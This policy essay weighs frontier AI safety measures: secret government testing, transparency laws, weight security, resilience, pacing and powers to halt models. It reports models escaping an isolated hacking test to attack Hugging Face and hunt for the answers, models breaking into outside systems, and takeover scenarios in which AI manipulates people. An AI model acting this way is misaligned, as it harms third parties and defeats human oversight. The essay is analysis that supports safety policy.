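In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but kept the text secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had a key role in the programme and that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

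The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has been allowed to read it. It is also unclear whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. If not, a measure meant to improve testing could end access for Britain's AISI, one of the most productive outside testers.

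The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing the test questions would let developers train for them, and publishing the flaws that Mythos found in classified systems would help foreign spies. But neither reason applies to the list of companies, the kinds of model covered or what happens when a model does badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to trust institutions about AI's most consequential results when they could have evidence they can check. This argument applies to a government's tests as well as a company's.

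Secrecy could also slow down defenders. The NSA protects American systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, and unrepaired flaws help it do so. If a test revealed a new way into widely used software, the agency might want to keep it secret. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the programme could tell if it had.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules and keep the contents of the tests secret. The government could name the companies, describe the kinds of danger it tests for and report each year how many models raised serious concerns. Members of Congress and inspectors with security clearances could examine the rest. California already plans something similar for incident reports. The federal programme apparently offered the public much less in its first months.

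### When the model is the attacker

The calculation with invented numbers assumes that attackers get a dangerous ability some time after its developer does. If the danger is that the model itself will act against people's intentions, the model has the ability from month 0. Defenders who were warned at month 1 and needed 8 months to build a defence would be 9 months late. To be ready in time, they would have to start 8 months before the model existed.

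Tests of the finished model can't give such a warning. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing weaker models before each large training run and using the results to forecast what the larger model will do, though some abilities appear only at larger scale. Another early sign is how much AI research a company has handed over to AI. Sarma and colleagues consider this the best indicator of sudden gains in ability, but expect companies to be reluctant to share the figures. They suggest that companies agree now on a standard way to measure it, so they can combine their figures later if they need to coordinate.

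Testing itself also becomes dangerous. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability that the company ran without its usual safeguards. OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, with just enough network access to install software. The models escaped through that connection and searched for the answers to the test. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case of one of its models entering outside systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model could spread by itself might end with the model doing so.

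A developer concerned about misuse can test a model first and then decide how heavily to guard it, but tests for loss of control require strong isolation from the start, when the developer knows least about what the model can do. The risk of loss of control also makes outside testing harder to reconcile with security. Apollo Research (2026) argues that tests for loss of control must be especially rigorous and hard for a model to game. That is a reason to let outsiders examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, but each outside site that runs the model is another place from which it could escape.

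Who should be told first also depends on the risk. If people may misuse a model, software companies and DNA suppliers need months of warning, but if a model has already escaped, its victims and anyone else running the same model need to know within hours. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but, according to OpenAI, told the company only on 3 August. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI later gave the victim special access to its models to help strengthen its defences against further attacks, but defenders had no head start against the first one.

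Outside defences can still limit the damage if they work without advance knowledge of the attacker. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in July didn't need to know that its author was an AI agent. Another member of the public became suspicious and opened the code only in a sealed environment. But these defences weaken as models get better at deceiving people.

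## Which measure should come first

No government or company can build up all four measures at once, so people argue about the order. The argument is confusing partly because "first" can mean what to start earliest or what to spend the most on. A data centre that can keep out foreign spies takes years to build, so a country might start one early even if it values other measures more. A reporting law can also come early because it costs very little.

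### The case for each measure

Evaluations should come first if their results would change how people spend the rest of their money. In an invented example, a government can afford to protect either hospitals against hackers or cities against an engineered virus, and it thinks the two dangers are equally likely to arrive first. The right choice would prevent $10 billion of damage and the wrong choice would prevent none, so a guess would prevent $5 billion on average. If tests of new AI models identified the right danger 80% of the time, the average would rise to $8 billion, and the tests would be worth up to $3 billion. They would be worth nothing if the government would protect the hospitals whatever the results.

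Sarma and colleagues give another reason to start with evaluations. They count the ability to evaluate AI systems among the few investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a completely different kind of technology. Skilled testers can learn to test a new kind of system, whereas a rule written for one kind of model may become useless.

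The case for transparency is that it imposes little burden and that people who disagree about much else can accept it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill. In October 2024 they published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Developers would tell the public when they first saw a major new ability in a model, even before release. They would also publish the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models are safe. Employees who reported serious risks would have legal protection. No official would have to approve the safety arguments, and the government could announce a new ability without naming the company.

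Ball and Kokotajlo thought AI might matter about as much as word processing, or might become more capable than people in general. They didn't know which, but they considered transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation in either case. They also feared that only a few companies and officials might know about a world-changing system.

In 2025, an even more divided group reached a similar conclusion in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best human workers can. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both sides still wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and whistleblowers to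 have stronger protection.

This agreement makes a transparency law easier to pass, but it doesn't show that the law would reduce risk more than another measure. The same group also agreed that governments should build technical expertise and help evaluate models, so agreement is almost as good a reason to put evaluations first. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* describes disclosure as a practical first step that would help policymakers decide whether they need stricter rules. That is reasonable, though a developer also has a commercial reason to prefer disclosure to stricter rules.

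Security should arguably come first because nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. A company that waits a year to secure its weights may lose them in the meantime, whereas a disclosure law can still work from the time Congress passes it, even if that is a year late.

However, other events are just as hard to reverse as the theft of model weights. A developer can't recall weights it has published, and people who die in an epidemic can't be brought back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that publishing a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to make biological weapons. If irreversible harm is the main concern, masks and DNA screening may therefore deserve early funding as much as weight security does.

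Defence and resilience have the widest reach because they work whoever builds the AI. The other three measures protect people less directly against a developer that refuses to cooperate. A foreign developer, for example, can ignore American tests, disclosure laws and security standards and then publish its model's weights. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack whichever model the attacker used, and can also use those backups after a fire.

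These arguments conflict only where the measures need the same scarce resource. A reporting law doesn't reduce the supply of masks for nurses. But an engineer who spends the year securing a developer's weights can't spend it repairing a water utility's software, and a legislature may have time for only one AI bill. In most cases, a government can pass a reporting law early and still spend most of its money on other measures.

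### Nonproliferation or resilience

The sharpest dispute over priorities is between people who want to keep dangerous AI out of most hands and people who would rather prepare society for its spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* is a leading statement of the first view, nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model weights, checking customers' identities, and seeking an international agreement not to publish the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

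Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government powers. The essay isn't a direct reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, but the two works differ on many premises.

Which measure should come first depends partly on whether attackers have a lasting advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that technologies that favour defenders should spread widely, while those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe should not. They put AI for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. A virus copies itself faster than people can develop a cure, and power companies may leave software unrepaired for years because they can't shut down their machines. They also point to the Cold War, when the United States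 spent heavily on defences against nuclear missiles but never built one that could stop a full attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan think people can change this balance. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that search for software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders came to rely on these programs and had an advantage in using them because they knew their own systems from the inside. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are now at real risk.

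The two sides are partly thinking of different systems. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a frequently updated browser such as Chrome can resist attacks well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a small government agency may not. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on stopping attackers before they release a pathogen, by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. That is a good answer to the claim that cures come too late, but only if suppliers screen their orders. In the FBI-supervised exercise, nearly all the suppliers filled the disguised orders.

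Researchers also disagree about whether AI has a bottleneck that governments can control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores. They propose adding software that disables a chip if someone moves it to the wrong country. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no real equivalent of uranium, because the main techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months.

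Chip controls can limit who trains the best model at a given time, but they are much less effective at containing one dangerous skill, because running a finished open-weight model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The time gained by restricting access to models can be estimated from the gap between the best models and widely available ones. Kapoor and Narayanan put this gap at a few months, which roughly fits recent estimates of four to seven months for hacking. But those estimates apply while Chinese developers freely publish strong models. If the United States and China agreed to withhold certain weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the gap could be longer, though nobody knows by how much because no such agreement exists.

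Kapoor and Narayanan's most important claim is that restriction must keep growing to have the same effect, and falling training costs support it. If better methods cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 123 after four years. Inspectors would then have to monitor thousands of universities and small companies instead of a few large data centres. The registry of high-end chips that Hendrycks and colleagues want would help, but officials would still have to judge how each small owner was using its chips. A lasting ban on one ability would therefore become more intrusive every year, for the same reason that Toner expects the adaptation buffer to run out.

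Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would end up licensing model releases and limiting what researchers can publish or where they can work. They cite two US precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to state in advance where they would stop.

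Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing AI developers would work, because good safeguards change too quickly. They would instead make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse. They would also ban open weights for models with expert ability, but it is unclear what counts as expert ability. By 2025 a leading model had already beaten most expert virologists on a written test, and open-weight models have probably caught up since. Governments would have to either accept such a score as expert ability and enforce the ban against models that people have already downloaded, or find a harder test.

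The last major disagreement is about how quickly institutions can act. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that once AI is prominent and the economy is growing, politicians will be more willing to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan are less optimistic about the American government, although they want it to do the same work. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to get warnings and advice to thousands of hospitals and utilities. Decades of added procedures and vetoes have made the federal government bad at this. A president, by contrast, can order restriction alone, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that gives the government powers over private industry. Restriction is also satisfying, because most of the burden falls on the companies that created the danger.

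This explanation is persuasive, but it also exposes a weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's position, because if the government is so bad at ordinary policymaking, society may not be ready when the months run out. They reply that better policymaking would help with every later technology, and that restriction relies on a single point of control. One discovery that made training much cheaper could make restriction ineffective, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

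The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" but gives governments time to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release can give defenders extra time, and they consider American export controls on chips a modest step. The two sides differ most over what to do if society still isn't ready when that time runs out.

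Which measure comes first should depend on the danger. In software, models spread quickly, nearly every organisation needs the same tools to defend itself, and a long restriction would hold back defenders too. A short delay followed by wide access for defenders is the better policy, provided somebody pays for the repairs. In biology, far fewer people need the most dangerous abilities, and one release could cause an epidemic. A stricter limit on publishing model weights is easier to justify there, at least until DNA screening is universal and essential workers have good masks.

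### What surveys of experts can settle

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% specialized in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government.

The respondents rated the importance and tractability of areas they knew about, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages,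 so the highest possible score was 25.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
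| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| Controlling who can reach a model | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities. An earlier expert survey also rated such tests highly. Together, these results are decent evidence that evaluation research is a good use of a small grant.

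The survey is weak evidence that evaluations matter more than security. Respondents considered access control as important as tests for deception, but it scored much lower because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with $1 billion might reasonably fund access control first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes for security, lasting two to five years.

The ranking is also fragile. Only three people rated the importance of tests for weapons of mass destruction, and their average implies two 5s and a 4. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the area would have dropped from second place to fourteenth. Respondents chose which areas to rate, so enthusiasts may have raised the scores of their own fields. The scale is crude too, since two people can both strongly agree that something would "significantly" reduce risk while imagining very different reductions.

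Most importantly, O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and concentrated on work on or around the model, so nobody rated a disclosure law, a stockpile of masks or a hospital's backup system. The survey can help a donor choose between technical projects, but a government can't use it to decide which of the four measures to put first.

*AI Security Priorities* drew on more than 20 experts and ranked tasks in AI security separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The top three for cost-effectiveness were a free collection of trusted security guidance, standards for the most demanding attack tests, and plans for responding to incidents. None of these made the top ten for importance, where a national deterrence strategy ranked first. So even within one field, the order depends heavily on whether experts consider total benefit or benefit per dollar.

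The other exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), collected the views of 272 experts but ranked dangers rather than measures. The experts considered weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI abilities, centralised power and false information among the most important. They thought the public was widely exposed to the risks, while developers and the bodies that govern them held most of the responsibility. This is a reason for governments to help pay for defence, because the people who need protection have little influence over how companies build AI.

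### How the order changes

The order depends partly on how soon transformative AI arrives, because some measures take longer to put in place than others. If it is two years away, a new building designed to resist foreign spies may not open in time, and Karnofsky doubts that a company could protect its weights from the strongest states by then without something like a pause. Confidential reporting and the distribution of masks that factories already make could start within months. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* adds that when progress is fast, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to learn whether companies are responding adequately.

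With ten years or more to prepare, slow work becomes much more valuable. Governments could replace old hospital systems and install clean-air equipment in schools, which they couldn't do in two years. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security policies assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be worse than building test facilities too early. They also warn against taking this reasoning too far. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for a present one.

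Someone who mainly fears misuse should usually favour defensive technology, since criminals can use whichever open-weight model has the weakest safeguards. If the main fear is theft by states, security comes first almost by definition. It is harder to choose a first measure against loss of control, because the danger may begin inside a company without outsiders knowing.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh considers that last threat and assumes there may be little time. Marsh wants the US government to start by finding out what AI companies are doing and preparing for an agreement with China to slow down. A temporary committee of Congress could demand documents and testimony from company leaders, and a registry of AI chips would make an agreement easier to check. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also treats openness as part of a deal between the two countries, in which neither has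 to trust the other's claims.

Marsh is much less sure about building data centres that can resist state-backed attackers, although doing so would greatly reduce the risk of theft. Strengthening the American position in a race might push China towards an agreement, but it might also make the United States less interested in one. Someone who expects a race to continue can therefore rank security near the top, while someone with similar fears who hopes for a deal ranks it lower.

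The order also depends on who is choosing. A company controls its own tests and model weights but can't reorganise a country's hospitals. A government can do that and can also require every developer to report. A donor gets the most from work that neither companies nor governments will pay for, such as testing by people who don't depend on the companies they examine.

Governments outside the United States and China have another reason to choose differently. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, compares policies across five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that improves itself. CFG began with more than 40 options, kept 20 and rated six as very urgent. The six included hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and funding safety research. A high-security data centre made the list of 20 but not the top six. That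 order is sensible for Europe, which by CFG's figures has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Europe has fewer leading models to protect than the United States, but its hospitals also need protection from attacks.

The table gives a reasonable order for each case, assuming that nothing else is unusual.

| Situation | First | Second | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years left | Transparency | Defences that already exist | Both can start within months, while new secure buildings may come too late |
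| Ten years or more left | Defence and resilience | Evaluations | There is time to replace weak systems, and testing skills stay useful as AI changes |
| Main threat is misuse | Defence and resilience | Evaluations | Criminals can avoid any one company's safeguards, and tests show defenders what to expect |
| Main threat is state theft | Security | Transparency, in confidence | Nobody can recover stolen weights, but developers can warn one another about attackers |
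| Main threat is loss of control | Transparency about internal research | Evaluations, in strict isolation | The danger may start inside a company, and a model may recognise a test |
| A frontier developer is choosing | Evaluations | Security | It controls its own models and needs to know which ones to guard most heavily |
| The US government is choosing | Transparency | Defence and resilience | A reporting law is cheap, and most public money can then go to hospitals and utilities |
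| A European government is choosing | Defence and resilience | Evaluations | It faces the same attacks but oversees few frontier developers |
| A donor with up to $10 million is choosing | Evaluations | Transparency | Small grants can support independent testers and people who study what companies disclose |

Real decisions require considering several rows of the table together. An American official who expects transformative AI within two years and mainly fears loss of control should press for confidential reports on automated research before anything else. If the same official mainly feared a biological attack ten years from now, they should put most of the money into DNA screening and cleaner air in public buildings.

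The measure ranked first in the table need not get the whole budget. In the worst case of the earlier calculation about warnings, theft and defence, no single improvement got defenders ready in time, but any two did. Once the cheapest and most useful part of one measure is in place, the next dollar will often do more good if it is spent on another.

People should also decide in advance what evidence would make them reorder these measures. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone planning for a distant date should reconsider if AI can finish software projects of several weeks alone or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the company's short research tasks unaided, though that figure excludes longer projects and the choice of what to study. A government whose plans assume it has ten years should already be checking whether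 it could start on the two-year list.

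## The objection that preparation is not enough

Some people think that carrying out the two-year list well would still leave the main danger in place. They argue that AI systems nobody can control may arrive before the preparations are finished, and that testing, disclosure, security and outside defences would not make those systems safe. Mild measures may also weaken the political will for stronger ones, since a legislature that has just passed a reporting law can tell voters it has dealt with AI. These critics think governments should concentrate on slowing or stopping the most dangerous research.

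### From a worldwide halt to an option to slow down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want the most drastic action, which is for governments to halt work worldwide on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

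*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes at length Soares's critique of the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. In the critique, Soares explains his low opinion of lesser measures. He thinks security measures would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, and he asks how oversight would solve the problem. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others put it above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. The comparison is fair about the burden of proof, because few people would cross a bridge with even a 2% chance of collapse, but no authority can close every AI laboratory in the world the way one can close a bridge.

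In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world so completely that even the US president could not stop them. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

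In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano estimates roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply a more than 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. These figures are one well-informed person's guesses.

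Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now" until they can protect their weights and research secrets, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He thinks that if a company built a very powerful model today and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance the model or the methods behind it would leak. Weak security would therefore make it much harder to slow down later, when slowing down might matter most. Christiano and Soares both want developers to stop some kind of work, but they disagree about whether security is worth much.

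The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for less. It appeared on 28 July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures. The letter asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed". Those tools would be used "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that society may need more time, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

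OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the signatories included senior executives. Still, a rough count on the first evening, using LinkedIn's employee numbers, found that only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Soares would have preferred the letter to mention an option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed about the wording but thought that "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

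### Whether dangerous systems will arrive first

Britain's AI Security Institute has become more worried about timing. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that risks appear while a model is still in development. On 29 November, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

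Some important preparations will take longer than that. The SL5 Task Force hopes developers will be able to protect their models from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, but Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence by November 2027. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027, but he accepts the world can't wait for the leaders' summit that November.

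Laws can also fall behind AI's capabilities. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a law took 14 months to draft, pass and bring into force, AI would be able to complete tasks four times as long by the time it took effect. If automated research halved the doubling time, the tasks would be 16 times as long.

But faster research may not produce such a jump. IFP thinks even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, for example because developers run short of data. Skills that AI learns in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, may also transfer poorly to messier work. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that progress sped up with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had shown no speedup by August.

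The evidence makes it plausible that superintelligence will arrive early, which is worrying. But it doesn't show that preparations started now would be useless. Many of them help before they are complete, and a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year leaves a two in three chance that it will take longer.

### Whether the four measures make a system safe

The four measures don't make a superintelligence safe on their own, and few of their supporters claim they do. The measures mostly don't change the model itself. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the letter observed that people can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will continue to do so when it matters.

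Defences outside the laboratory could also fail in ways that ordinary emergency plans don't cover. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano described an AI system that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. Naming a lead agency in advance would help officials respond, but it wouldn't help them work out whom to believe.

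Methods that change the model itself are not ready either. AISI says in its letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Christiano expects that grading models' work better during training will help for the next few generations of AI, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will help find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

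This argument is a good reason to want more time, but it does little to justify abandoning preparation. If researchers must rely on AI to solve the problem, they will need to notice when it is cheating and stop anyone from stealing it. Mowshowitz accepts that security and oversight are insufficient but considers them necessary. One commentator he quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew. The commentator thinks six extra months might be decisive now, whereas a year's pause in the days of GPT-2 would have changed nothing.

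The objection also applies much more to loss of control than to misuse. A respirator protects a nurse from an engineered virus whether or not anyone has solved alignment. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records Burnham telling Parliament that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain some of the rise. A halt to frontier research would not stop those attackers from using the models they already have.

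### Whether mild laws use up political will

California's experience suggests that a mild law doesn't prevent stronger proposals. About a year after SB 53 passed, the governor's administration was asking for the power to shut down dangerous models. The legislators behind the leading state laws also returned to the subject. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the summer's incidents a "warning shot", which suggests that the sponsors don't think the problem is solved.

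The incidents probably did more than the earlier laws to keep attention on the subject. Without the incidents, California might have stopped at SB 53, though nobody can check this.

A mild law is more likely to obstruct a strong one if it forbids others to go further. This was a central complaint about a federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could block stronger regulation just when politicians had become willing to consider it. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws but require licences for some evaluators. Congress could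 reduce the danger by making any such override expire after a few years.

### How pacing would work

"Pacing" could mean anything from a tax credit to a ban. IFP's version starts by identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and setting a threshold for each. When a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work. That work could include making models safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading the benefits of AI by serving more customers or building scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

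Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for AI agents that design its next model. After crossing a threshold, it might reduce that share to 20%, use 25% of its total computing power to serve customers and use 15% for safety research. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. IFP mainly wants to prevent jumps like the one in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability from happening every week or even every day.

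Once a company has crossed a threshold, whether pacing is still preparation or has become restriction depends on the strength of the incentive. A company would be free to refuse a modest subsidy for safety research. But a company that expected automated research to give it a decisive lead would ignore the subsidy, and a penalty large enough to change its mind would work much like a ban. Pacing that slowed a determined company would therefore be a restriction, though one the government had prepared in advance.

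The scheme has some practical problems too. A company could dispute that it had crossed a threshold, as in Karnofsky's grey zone. Customers could use their extra computing power for their own AI research, and some safety research also makes models more capable. IFP leaves open which activities to cover, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how much time officials would have to make decisions if progress remained exponential.

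Pacing AI development across borders would also require ways to check what other countries were doing. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to develop verification technology together, and to build a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. Research at MIRI suggests one method. If an operator reports enough about how it ran a model, another computer can reproduce the model's internal calculations exactly. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the calculations and check whether the results matched the operator's report. They would still need a way to find undeclared computers.

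*Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme GovAI published before the letter, had already linked pauses to tests for dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" abilities, though such agreement is easier to reach before anyone has to define "sufficiently".

### Who could order a model stopped

The Next Web reported that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public.

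Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. He also thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock objected that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so he expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

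Hashim preferred the draft's provisions on company security to those in the FRONTIER Act, and welcomed its ways of handling escaped models and automated research. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War gave it an understandable reason to want a court involved, but a court can restrain a hostile official without starting from rules that favour the developer. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

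*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. One is that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Others include the lack of a legal right to examine models, weak controls on training and internal use, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases.

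The committee admires AISI's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a developer will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. The committee wants ministers who answer to Parliament to make the final decision about acceptable risks, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the decision on each model to a judge.

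The British government hasn't promised such a power. In September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair only that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. Burnham went somewhat further on 30 November, setting out four principles for international discussion. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should report incidents rapidly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and everyone should aim to maximise AI's benefits.

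Even a strong British law would have limited reach. The committee notes that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies. Britain could ban a company from offering a model to British customers, but it couldn't stop a training run in California or remove open weights from computers around the world. The power to block deployment would also come too late if a model escaped during testing.

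A court hearing could also be too slow. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after it first warned about the model's hacking ability. A better design might let an agency immediately order a halt of a week or two, then require a court to end or extend it after weighing the possible harm on both sides. That would limit how long a government could use the power against a company it disliked.

### Whether slowing down alone would help

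The employees ask for coordination in their letter because a careful company that slows down alone may let a careless one win. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already, on 4 June, called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

An invented example shows how a lone pause could achieve nothing. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building a superintelligence first, and a 20% chance of losing control of it if it does. Its careless rival has a 40% chance of being first and a 30% chance of losing control. The total risk is:

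0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 24%

If the careful company pauses to improve its safeguards, its own chance of losing control might fall to 10%, but its chance of being first might fall to 30%. The total risk is then:

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 24%

The pause has made no difference. If both companies paused, kept their places in the race and halved their chances of losing control, the total would fall to 12%.

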